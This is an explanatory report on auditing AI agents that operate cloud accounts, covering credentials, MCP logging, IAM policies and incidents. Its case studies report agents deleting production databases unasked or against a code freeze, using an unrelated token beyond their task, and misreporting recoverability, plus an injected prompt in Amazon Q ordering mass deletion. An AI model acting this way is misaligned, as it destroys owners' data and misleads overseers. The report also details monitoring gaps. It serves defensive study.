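# Monitoring AI agents that change cloud resources in software and machine-learning pipelines

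## How an AI agent comes to run commands on a cloud account

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly issuing commands or calls to other programs and reading the results, until it finishes the task. Software companies now give agents work that operations engineers used to do, such as creating servers, changing network settings and deleting unused resources. Much of this work happens in an account with a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, where one command can start a hundred machines or delete a database. Monitoring an agent there means tracking its commands well enough that somebody can tell what it did, on whose authority, and whether people wanted the result.

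### Pipelines and what they can reach

Many changes to a company's software reach the cloud through a pipeline, a fixed series of automated jobs that starts when a programmer submits new code. This is usually called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. One job builds the program and another tests it. If nothing fails, a later job installs the new version in production, the systems that customers use. MLOps (machine-learning operations) applies the same idea to models, with jobs that prepare data, train a model and release it. These jobs mostly run with nobody watching, and they need permission to alter the cloud account because deploying a new version means replacing the running software.

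How sensitive a cloud resource is depends mostly on how hard it would be to undo damage to it and how many people rely on it. A production database is highly sensitive by both measures. A backup can make an otherwise catastrophic loss of that database repairable in an afternoon, so the backup is at least as sensitive as the original. Secrets (passwords and access keys) and permission settings are also sensitive because changing them alters what people and programs can do elsewhere in the account. Logs provide evidence after an accident, and deployment settings determine which code runs in production. A test database full of invented records can be deleted at any time, but a database's name doesn't guarantee that it is one.

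### Model, harness and credential

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, runs the commands that the model writes, returns the results and applies the user's permission settings. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* makes the same distinction for agents in general, and says the harness also manages context, which is the text that the model works from at each step.

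A harness can give the model access to a cloud account in two main ways. It can provide a shell, where the model can run any command the machine accepts. Or it can connect to an MCP server, a program that offers a set of defined tools, such as particular cloud operations, through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Many harnesses offer both.

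A cloud provider acts only on requests that come with a valid credential. The credential usually belongs to a role, a cloud identity with a set of permissions that people, programs or agents take on for a limited time. The provider carries out a request if the role's permissions allow it. AWS guidance on its security blog tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, whatever its task. For example, an agent with permission to delete stored files, and a tool that can make the call, might delete any file the permission covers.

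So a good deal depends on whose role the agent has, and that varies with where it runs.

An agent on a developer's machine normally works with that person's credentials. AWS notes that developers often give agents administrator roles or even production roles, which have broad permissions because a person was expected to use them with judgement. The developer is nearby, though, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that a user can interrupt the agent at any point and redirect it.

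When a pipeline job starts the agent, say to repair a deployment that failed overnight, the agent inherits the job's credentials. The team probably chose the permissions on those credentials for a fixed script that an engineer could read beforehand. There may be no user present to interrupt the agent. The log will show the pipeline's role, although one person submitted the code that triggered the job and another may have written the agent's instructions months ago.

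A company can also host an agent as a service with its own role. On AgentCore, AWS's hosting environment for agents, the company sets an execution role when it creates the service, and that role's permissions apply to everything the agent does. The agent's code can narrow them by requesting temporary credentials with an extra policy attached, which allow only what both the role and the policy permit. Of the three arrangements, this one shows most clearly whether an agent made a given change. It may still not show who asked for the change, because the role belongs to the service, which may take requests from hundreds of people.

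### One deletion from start to finish

Suppose a developer tells the agent on her laptop to delete the test database left over from last week's load test. She knows which database she means and why it can be deleted. She also knows that another team owns a database with a very similar name, but she doesn't think to tell the agent.

The model works from her sentence and the rest of its context, perhaps including a list of databases it requested a moment earlier. It outputs a request to run one exact command on one identifier, often with a line of explanation. Her instruction was loose, and if the model had to guess which database she meant, nothing in the command shows that the identifier was a guess. The explanation may mention it, but that is also only model output. For this reason, *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the work of coding agents, treats an agent's reports as claims, and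 stores the evidence before any inference from it.

At this point the harness has more information about what happened than any later stage will. It has the instruction, the model's text, the exact command and, soon after, the printed result, and it can save them in order as a session record. But it often can't capture the command's full effect. The printed result is a fair guide when the command deletes one database, but if the model wrote a script, the script may make forty calls while the harness sees only the command that ran it and the text it printed.

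Tools that log prompts and tool calls lose track of what a shell command sets off, and tools that log the operating system's activity don't record its purpose. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a semantic gap and presents a program that captures both kinds of data on the agent's machine. The program connects them by tracking which process started which, linking events that occur within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and matching file names and commands in the model's output against later system activity. It slowed three coding tasks by 2.9 percent on average. For cloud work, such a trace can show a request leaving the agent's machine but not the resulting change in the provider's data centre, such as the deletion of a database.

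The harness sends the command through a shell or through MCP. In the shell, the provider's command-line program translates the command into a request to the cloud API, the interface through which the provider accepts management operations. With MCP, the harness sends the tool's name and arguments to the MCP server, which makes the request. The request doesn't have to include the conversation that explains the command, and it usually doesn't. Earlier versions of MCP used a session identifier to link the calls of one connection. The Agentic AI Foundation, the protocol's steward, explains that the July 2026 revision drops this identifier. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that every request is self-contained. AWS still shows a session identifier in the sample log entry for its own MCP server, but the sample uses a protocol version from 2024.

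On the laptop, the agent uses the developer's own credential, which identifies only her, even though she asked for the work, the model chose the command, and the harness ran it. If the command went through the shell, the request looks much as it would if she had typed it herself. If it went through an MCP server that AWS runs, AWS attaches a context key, a fact about the request that permission policies can test.

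The provider then checks the role's permissions and carries out the deletion. It has information that perhaps nobody earlier in the chain has checked, such as which other resources depend on the database and whether another operation is under way, but it doesn't have the reason for the request. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a split in which the caller keeps the intent and the provider receives only individual calls on shared resources. In its example, Agent A must permanently destroy a virtual machine (a rented computer), while Agent B must destroy the same machine and build a replacement. If B deletes the machine first, A's deletion fails, and when A tries again it destroys B's replacement. Permissions would not have prevented this, since each agent was authorized to delete what it deleted. Li and colleagues propose a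 layer in front of the provider that keeps each session's intent attached to its calls, which would also help an auditor, but they are still building it and have only preliminary results.

Finally, the provider records the request in its audit log, which on AWS is called CloudTrail. Each entry gives the identity behind the request, the time, the source address, the action and its parameters. Entries for calls to the AWS MCP Server also include an exact copy of the tool's parameters. AWS classifies the calls that its managed MCP servers pass on to other services as data events, its term for logged requests at the level of data or individual operations, and the customer has to turn on logging for those. CloudTrail's files don't list events in order, so an auditor must reconstruct the sequence. An entry can show that a role deleted a database at 14:07, but to find out whether it was the right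 database, the auditor has to ask the developer or check the session record, if someone kept one.

Language models can recover much about a cloud change from API records, according to Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*. Their system, NSync, infers what an engineer altered and then updates the company's configuration files to match. Across 372 test scenarios, it averaged 80 percent accuracy with a single attempt and reached 97 percent when one success in three attempts was enough. The scenarios came from realistic, legitimate changes, so the scores measure how well a model can reconstruct what somebody meant to build, not whether it could tell an intended deletion from an unwanted one.

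### The routes to the cloud compared

The command line is one of four common ways to call a cloud provider's API. A software development kit (SDK) is a library that lets a program make the same requests from its own code. The web console is the provider's website, where an engineer clicks through menus. With infrastructure as code, engineers describe the resources they want in files, and a tool such as Terraform compares the files with what exists. Terraform's `plan` command lists the changes it would make, and its `apply` command makes them.

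Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, built a prototype agent for each of the four routes and tested them on managing virtual machines in Microsoft Azure. Each agent had three creation tasks, with eight trials per task under different prompts, then three update tasks and five monitoring tasks. A creation trial that ran past 100 steps counted as a failure. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps.

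| Route | Creating | Updating | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDK | 67%, 4.5 steps | 67%, 2.0 steps | 80%, 1.25 steps |
| Command line | 100%, 1.6 steps | 67%, 3.0 steps | 80%, 1.0 step |
| Infrastructure as code | 100%, 2.0 steps | 33%, 5.0 steps | 40%, 2.5 steps |
| Web console | 33%, 46.0 steps | 67%, 20.0 steps | 100%, 2.75 steps |

The agents ran on GPT-4-generation models, so their success rates are now mainly of historical interest. More relevant to monitoring, the researchers rated each route on "observability", which they define as the ease of tracing how a task was carried out. The rating is one axis of a summary chart, and the text gives no figures for it. A later post by the same researchers, Project Vera's *The quest for AI Agents as DevOps* (2026), explains the differences. Command-line and SDK agents got precise error messages and return codes, web agents could see the system's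 state on the screen, and the infrastructure-as-code agent did badly when the full state didn't fit in its context. The post attributes the web agent's results on updates to seeing the state on screen, but the table weakens that explanation because the command-line and SDK agents succeeded just as often in far fewer steps.

The study covers what the agent can observe while it works, but doesn't measure how easily an auditor can review that work afterwards. Providers' audit services record changes to infrastructure whichever route an engineer takes, as the NSync researchers point out, so the provider's records differ less between routes than one might expect. The larger difference is probably in the records the customer has. Infrastructure as code can leave a reviewed file and a saved plan that shows what the tool was going to do. A command leaves one line of text, and an SDK program leaves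 its source code if somebody kept it. A session in the web console may leave nothing outside the provider's log. Infrastructure as code therefore looks like the easiest route to audit, as long as everybody uses it. However, engineers regularly bypass it in emergencies, and an agent that also has a shell can do the same.

### Where to watch

People who want to monitor agents disagree about which point on this path to rely on. Some would monitor the cloud platform, because every route ends in the provider's API and the audit log doesn't depend on what the agent reports about its own actions. Others would monitor the agent's session, where the instruction and the command still appear together. The rest would check commands before they run, because even a complete record of a deletion can't restore the database.

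People disagree about whether a log, or a model's own explanation, can show what the agent was trying to do. They also disagree about how well methods made for monitoring people work for agents. Security teams have long experience of watching human operators, but AWS points out that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, and its permissions may have been set when a person was expected to think before using them. Responsibility is also disputed. The log entry correctly names the developer's role, but it doesn't settle whether the developer, the model's choice of identifier, or the colleague who gave the role its permissions accounts for the missing database.

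## Incidents in which agents destroyed or endangered cloud resources

Most public information about agents destroying cloud resources comes from owners who posted about their losses and vendors who responded. Owners usually post within a day or two, before anyone knows how much data can be recovered, so the first account of a case tends to report the greatest loss. Five cases are documented well enough to follow from the task to the outcome: three deletions of production databases, an AWS outage whose cause Amazon disputes, and an act of tampering that did no damage.

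### Replit's agent during a code freeze

Replit is a service where people build and host software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building a product there and had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes without permission. He told the agent eleven times not to make changes, according to *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, an October 2026 article in the Japanese trade publication @IT.

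The agent was working on the development version of his product, but it could also reach the production database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed this in a post that NDTV reproduced, and called it unacceptable. Replit did not yet separate development databases from production ones automatically, so the agent could use its ordinary access and didn't have to find or borrow a credential.

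According to @IT, the model reasoned that recreating the database's tables was the cleanest fix. The agent ran a function that wiped the database, deleting more than 1,200 records. The freeze prohibited any change to production, so this case had an unusually simple warning sign. It is unclear how long the agent had been violating the freeze before the deletion.

Lemkin reported the incident on X with screenshots of the agent's replies. Those replies make up much of the public evidence, but they were wrong about whether the database could be recovered. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the agent admitting to "a catastrophic error in judgment". The agent also replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in a later post, reprinted by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked.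 Fortune (2025) describes him recovering the data manually, and Masad said that Replit had backups all along.

Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). A session record of this run would therefore have contained a usable account of the commands and a false account of the damage. Somebody had to try the platform's own recovery tools to find out whether the data still existed. Replit responded by separating development and production databases and adding a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

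### Alexey Grigorev's `terraform destroy`

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering and machine learning, and hosts its course platform on AWS. In a case that reached the press in March 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a website for a second project. He wanted the new site to share the course platform's network to save money. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that Claude Code recommended a separate Terraform project and that he overruled it.

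The agent ran on his new laptop with permission prompts switched off, presumably using his own AWS credentials. He works alone and kept development and production in one Terraform project, so anything that could delete one could delete the other.

Terraform records the real resources that a project manages in a list called the state file. It treats anything missing from the list as not yet built, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list. Grigorev's state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform found an empty list on the new laptop. The first warning sign was that it planned to build about a hundred resources, where he expected five or six. The agent was already carrying out the plan while he wondered about the number.

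Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, leave production alone, and show him what it would delete first. While the agent worked, he archived the old state file and moved the archive to the laptop. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's list now described the production system. The agent then suggested running `terraform destroy` instead of deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev agreed because he didn't know Terraform's list had changed.

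Grigorev gives no clock times, but he had time between the odd plan and the deletion to pack up a file on one computer and move it to another, so someone who knew what to look for could have stepped in. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That explains the empty state file, but Grigorev also saw the command and let it run. He says he doesn't blame Claude, and that working by hand he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `destroy`.

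Grigorev noticed a problem when the website failed to load. He found no database in the AWS console and asked the agent, which replied, "Oh, sorry, your database is gone." AWS's list of database events showed a backup from two o'clock that morning, but the backup was missing because deleting the database had also deleted its snapshots. He paid for a higher level of support and got a reply in 40 minutes. AWS had kept a copy that customers can't see, and it took a day to make it visible in his account. He restored everything from that copy.

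The audit log could have helped only a little here, because unpacking a file on a laptop, the step that turned a sensible cleanup into a disaster, sent no request to AWS. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, moved the new site to its own Terraform project, and set up a nightly copy of the database in separate storage.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the storage volume that held the database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where programmers test changes before release. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting the volume, which was at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete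 anything. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent made the request with an access token that it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete production volumes. Crane blames Railway for this and writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it carries unlimited rights. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, restricted to one workspace or one project, and concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane seems to be wrong that Railway offered nothing narrower, although he seems to have described his own token correctly.

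The agent deleted the volume with a single request to Railway's API that identified the volume by a string of characters. When asked afterwards to explain itself, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a later explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. Crane's figure of nine seconds appears to cover only the deletion. Anybody could have intervened only before that, during the mismatch and the agent's search for a token.

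Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. The records were better than in most cases because he had the exact command and the agent's text. Railway had an authenticated request, which Abdelwahab said its API honoured just as it would have honoured one from a pipeline.

Press accounts of the case differ mostly on how much data was lost, because the facts changed. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had not told Crane whether it could recover the data. He believed the backups had been deleted with the volume that held them, and he had restored a three-month-old copy. People were arriving at his customers' businesses to collect cars whose bookings no longer existed, so he spent Saturday helping the customers rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database, which Tom's Hardware also reported, and Abdelwahab reports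 that Crane got all the data back. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. Railway (2026) has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay that dashboard deletions already had.

### The Kiro outage at AWS

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an AWS outage in December 2025. According to GeekWire's account of the claims, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. @IT describes the original task as a minor bug fix in Cost Explorer, the service that shows AWS customers their spending.

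Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report. Amazon confirmed a disruption to Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions and blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. According to The Decoder, the company told the Financial Times that an engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

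These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. A role with too many permissions explains how a deletion could go through, but not why a person or an agent would choose to delete a working environment in order to repair it. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't address that reported choice. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done equal damage, but the rebuttal includes no command, log or session record that would help an outsider judge whether an engineer would have done so.

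The time from warning to loss is therefore unknown. Amazon says that no customer contacted it about an outage, but doesn't say who noticed it. It doesn't describe the recovery either, but says that a colleague must now review access to production as a new safeguard.

### The prompt planted in Amazon Q

Programmers can install Amazon Q Developer, another AWS coding agent, as an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an outsider inserted a prompt into the extension's published code. The prompt described the task as cleaning a system and instructed the agent to delete local files, as well as storage, servers and user accounts on AWS, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

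The configuration of the extension's build pipeline contained a GitHub token with more access than the pipeline needed, as AWS acknowledges in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The outsider used the token to add code to the project, and the pipeline automatically included that code in the next release. If the prompt had run, it would presumably have used whatever cloud credentials were on each programmer's machine.

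*Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) dates the prompt's insertion to 13 July and its public release to 17 July. Security researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and a clean version followed by the next day, according to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (mbgsec, 2025), a copy of a press report. The prompt had been in the code for ten days, and in the released product for six, before outsiders reported it. Detection failed because nobody at AWS acted on the change, although the project's public history recorded it throughout.

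AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had kept it from running, so there was nothing to recover. AWS first wrote in its bulletin that somebody had attempted a modification and that no end users were affected. Two days later, it stated that the malicious code had gone out with the extension. The outsider's purpose is uncertain, because the prompt plainly called for destruction but Johnivan reports that the person wanted to warn users about weak security.

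### Cases from the second half of 2026

More incidents have been reported since, mostly with weaker evidence. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test database and destroyed it, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report whose title quotes the agent accepting the blame. Backups saved only part of the data, so the outcome was worse than in any of the three database deletions above, though the incident got much less attention than PocketOS.

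In October a Swedish newspaper, Aftonbladet, reported that an agent had erased the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from a production company's server. The dispute over the cause resembles the one over Kiro, although the edit was stored on a file server rather than in a software pipeline. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup system. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* presents this as a finding that AI was not the cause, whereas Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that TV4's programme director did not rule AI out. The raw footage survived, and the broadcast has moved from November to 2027.

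In a November case, an agent endangered cloud resources, though no deletion was reported. The founder of the cloud platform Primcloud accused a Railway employee of trying to break into the platform's systems. The employee said he had been testing whether an agent could create accounts on other companies' platforms and had stopped it when it got out of control. According to Inc. Russia, Railway's chief executive described the program as a tool for finding vulnerabilities and said its creator had stopped it within 15 minutes. These descriptions of the task differ, so an auditor would need the original instruction to tell whether the agent had exceeded its task or performed it.

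The same month, a law professor at the University of Chicago came back from lunch to a note in which Claude reported accidentally deleting his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Although the files were personal, the case is useful for comparison because the first alert was the agent's own message, which was accurate.

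### What the cases have in common

All five main cases involved access wider than the job required. At PocketOS it was a token meant for web domains, at AWS a misconfigured role, and in Grigorev's project a single state that covered both development and production. Even the Amazon Q tampering began with a token that allowed too much. This partly supports Amazon's argument about Kiro, because narrower permissions would have limited the damage whether a person or an agent chose the command.

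The three database owners also had limited knowledge of their own backups. Lemkin believed the agent when it reported that no rollback was possible. Grigorev and Crane discovered that deleting the original had also deleted the backups they could see, and they depended on a copy held by the provider. Organisations can't count on the provider having such a copy, as Antipov's case shows.

The cases differ in who wanted a deletion and in how the error arose.

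| Case | Did anybody ask for the deletion? | Source of the error | From first warning sign to deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No, the owner had forbidden changes | The agent acted against an instruction | Unclear |
| Grigorev | Yes, the owner approved it | The state file had changed, so the approval covered production | Several steps, with time to move a file between computers |
| PocketOS | No | The agent guessed that only staging would be affected | Unclear, with nine seconds for the deletion |
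| Kiro | Unclear, but engineers had allowed changes | Disputed | Unknown |
| Amazon Q | Yes, an outsider did | Tampering with the agent's software | Ten days in the code, with no deletion |

Grigorev approved a command whose meaning depended on a file that the agent had replaced, so his instruction became ambiguous after he had formed it. The agent hadn't disobeyed him, and he hadn't made a typing error. In the Kiro incident, if the report is accurate, the ambiguity was different, because the permission to make changes didn't specify how drastic they could be. At PocketOS, deletion wasn't part of the agent's job, so there was no instruction about it to interpret.

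### Why publicised cases give no rate

For a case to become public, somebody has to notice the loss, connect it with an agent, and decide to tell people. Embarrassment or a quick recovery makes this less likely. The PocketOS deletion became an international news story, but an earlier deletion using the same Railway API operation led to two forum threads. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer set out to delete one of two conflicting volumes and picked the one with the production data. The customer asked for help on Railway's forum in *PostgresSQL Volume lost*. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The posts don't mention an agent, so this may have been a person's mistake.

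Incident databases inherit this problem and can add new errors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that describes incidents in AI-generated summaries of news reports. The entry on Lemkin's case, OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), lists permanent data loss, although the rollback had worked. The entries for the other two deleted databases are OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Both list significant data loss, but both owners got their data back, so a damage total based on these entries would get the outcome wrong in all three cases.

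The number of incidents can also depend on which parts of a company are included. The Financial Times counted a second Amazon outage linked to AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. It might therefore be included in a count for Amazon but would not be in one for AWS.

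Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies, and many had never been public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Such a large count isn't necessarily more informative than a smaller one, because the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some designed to provoke bad behaviour, and even a low failure rate produces a number of that size. The count also includes escapes from test environments and attempts to evade monitoring, which are different problems from deleted databases.

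Estimating how often agents cause damage requires records of ordinary use, including sessions in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic has such records for Claude Code and, according to @IT, looked for harmful actions that the user hadn't requested and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The share was 6.3 percent where users approved commands by hand and 2.4 percent where an automatic classifier checked them. The article doesn't make clear what these are percentages of, which could be all sessions or some group already picked out as risky. The 6.3 percent figure would mean that serious unrequested damage is routine if it covered all sessions, but not if it covered only a risky group.

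## The case for watching at the platform: audit logs that identify agents

Cloud providers already log requests to change a customer's account, whether or not anything goes wrong. The same log records these requests however an agent reaches the provider's API, so proponents argue that it is the only record that doesn't depend on which agent or harness someone chose. It even covers an agent that a developer installed without telling anyone, whereas a session record exists only if the harness saved one.

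The provider also writes the log, so it doesn't include an agent's false claims, such as when Replit's agent told its user that a rollback was impossible. CloudTrail keeps a recent history of configuration changes that customers can read but can't edit. To keep entries for longer, a customer sets up a trail, which delivers log files to a storage bucket. These are ordinary files, so they are safe from the agent only if its role has no rights over the bucket or the trail's settings. Companies often put the bucket in a separate account for this reason.

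Security teams already have tools that read these logs. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that the events a trail logs are also available in EventBridge, an AWS service that can start an action, such as paging an engineer, when a matching event arrives. A company that pages someone when a person deletes a production database can do the same when an agent deletes one. The team will usually want to know whether a person or an agent did it, but that is hard to tell when the agent uses the developer's role.

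### How AWS marks an agent's requests

AWS can tell an agent's requests from a developer's if the agent works through an MCP server that AWS runs. It launched previews of four such servers at re:Invent 2025. The most general one, the AWS MCP Server, can call more than 15,000 API operations, according to AWS's introduction to permissions for these servers. It acts with the developer's own credentials. According to its user guide (AWS, 2026), it adds two context keys to every request. The key `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when a request came through any of the managed servers. The key `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of the server, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

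AWS adds the keys inside its own service, so the caller can't forge them. A policy can therefore treat the same role differently depending on how a request arrived. The following statement, adapted from AWS's sample for stored files, blocks the deletion of databases and their snapshots through any managed server:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["rds:DeleteDBInstance", "rds:DeleteDBSnapshot"],
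  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"Bool": {"aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"}}
}
```

A developer whose role carries this statement can still delete a database by hand, because the statement applies only when the key is true. AWS's reference on context keys is slightly unclear about direct requests, describing the key as both absent and false, but the statement doesn't block them in either case.

These policies are easy to get subtly wrong. A test of whether `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` equals "true" never succeeds, because that key contains a server's name. AWS's introduction also has a sample for EKS, its service for running Kubernetes clusters, that denies requests when the server's name is not `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`. Judging by its label, the statement is meant to block requests from other MCP servers. But AWS treats a "not equals" test as met when the key is missing, so the statement would also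 block people who call EKS directly. The version in AWS's security guidance avoids this by also checking that the request came through an MCP server.

Companies that blocked the servers early on may no longer be blocking them. The servers originally had their own permissions, such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMCP`, which a company could deny. AWS has since moved away from these, and its troubleshooting guide has an entry for customers whose Deny policies on the old permissions no longer block access. Those customers presumably need to rewrite the policies with the context keys.

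### Two log entries for one deletion

A deletion through the AWS MCP Server can produce two entries in CloudTrail. One records the agent's call to the server's tool, and the other records the request the server then makes to the database service. In AWS's sample, the tool-call entry has the event name `CallTool` and the type `AwsMcpEvent`.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `userIdentity` | The user or role behind the call |
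| `eventTime`, `sourceIPAddress` | When the call arrived, and from which address |
| `requestParameters` | The tool's name and an exact copy of its parameters |
| `responseElements` | The tool's reply, and whether there was an error |
| `resources` | The AWS resource involved |
| `readOnly` | Whether the call only read information |
| `mcpEventDetails` | The session identifier, protocol version, server name and version, and running time |

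The parameters are the most useful part, because an agent uses the same tool, `call_aws`, to list databases and to delete one. Another of the server's tools, `run_script`, runs Python code that the agent has written, and a single call can lead to many requests.

Names in the log don't always match what the developer sees. AWS warns that CloudTrail drops a prefix from tool names, so `aws___retrieve_skill` appears as `retrieve_skill`. AWS also mentions an event named `CallReadWriteTool`, so an alert that matches only `CallTool` could miss some calls.

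Logs from other managed servers may contain less detail. AWS's *Logging Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio MCP calls using Amazon CloudTrail* describes logging for a server used in data and machine-learning work, and its sample entry replaces the tool's arguments with asterisks. An auditor with only that entry would know which tool the agent used but not what it used the tool on.

The entry for the request to the database service is the better one to alert on, because it records the deletion itself. AWS's security guidance lists three fields that identify the MCP server in that entry: `userIdentity.invokedBy`, `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent`. In its sample, all three contain `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`. The sample for the SageMaker server has that server's name in the same fields. A workshop exercise called *CloudTrail* instead tells participants to look for `CalledViaAWSMCP` in `additionalEventData`.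 An alert should use `invokedBy`, because two AWS documents print full entries with the server's name in that field, whereas the exercise doesn't reproduce an entry containing `CalledViaAWSMCP`.

The other two fields are weaker choices. The client supplies the `userAgent` text on ordinary requests, and AWS warns customers not to rely on it to keep unauthorised parties out. The `sourceIPAddress` field normally shows where a request came from, but AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* says that for AWS services it contains only the service's domain name. The entry for the deletion therefore doesn't include the address of the developer's laptop, so an auditor has to look for it in the entry for the tool call.

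### Which events to switch on

By default, a trail logs management events, such as deleting a whole database, but not data events, such as deleting one file from S3 (AWS's file storage) or one item from a table in AWS's DynamoDB database. The customer has to add data events separately for each type of resource, and AWS charges extra for them. A default trail would record that an agent deleted a storage bucket, but not which files it had removed beforehand. EventBridge gets only what the trail logs, so an alert on file deletions won't fire unless someone has turned on data events for S3.

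AWS's documents are inconsistent about how requests from MCP servers are classified. The security guidance classifies them all as data events, but its sample shows an agent reading a file from S3, which is a data event whether or not the request comes through an MCP server. The SageMaker server's sample shows a request that adds work to a data-processing cluster, which AWS logs as a management event. The most likely explanation is that the category depends on the operation and not on whether an MCP server sent the request, although AWS's guidance doesn't state this. A cautious customer would turn on data-event logging for the resources that hold important data, and could then have an agent delete a test file and a test database through the server to see which log entries appear.

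It is harder to be sure that a trail will include the entry for the tool call. AWS's sample entry for the AWS MCP Server classes the call as a data event. Customers must specify a resource type to log data events, according to AWS's *AdvancedEventSelector*, but AWS's table of those types has no row for the AWS MCP Server. The SageMaker server's tool calls are management events, so a trail should include them without extra settings.

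Customers can limit the cost of data events by filtering them by operation, resource or the identity behind the request. The `invokedBy` field is not one of the available filters, so customers cannot pay to log only the requests that came through an MCP server.

### Session tags on a company's own MCP server

Many companies run their own MCP servers, either copies of ones that AWS publishes or ones they have written. AWS doesn't add its context keys to requests from these servers, but a server can mark its own requests with session tags, which are labels it attaches when it requests temporary credentials from AWS. In AWS's sample code, the server requests credentials for a role and adds a tag called `AccessType` with the value `AI`, which lasts as long as the credentials do. A policy can then deny deletion whenever `aws:PrincipalTag/AccessType` equals `AI`, which has the same effect as the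 statement above.

Session tags need more trust than context keys because the customer's own code sets them. AWS points out that the customer must trust that nobody has modified that code, and recommends checking that every running copy of the server adds the tags. If one copy doesn't, its requests look like a person's, and a policy that tests for the tag won't apply to them.

The tags are also less convenient in the log. CloudTrail records them in the `AssumeRole` entry for the credential request, under `requestParameters.principalTags`. To find the tags for a deletion, an auditor has to take the session name from the deletion's entry and look for the `AssumeRole` entry with the same name. AWS's sample code uses one fixed name, `mcp-server-session`. A server that works for twenty developers should probably give each session its own name so that auditors can use it to tell one developer's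 deletions from another's.

### Google Cloud, Azure, Kubernetes and code hosts

Google Cloud sorts the log entries for its own MCP servers by the type of permission each operation needs. Operations that change configuration need an `ADMIN_WRITE` permission and go to the Admin Activity log, which is always on. Operations that read or write data, or only read configuration, go to the Data Access log. Google Cloud leaves this log off by default for MCP because it can grow very large, and may charge customers who turn it on. To turn it on for MCP alone, a customer has to enable the `DATA_READ` type for a service called Google Cloud MCP servers.

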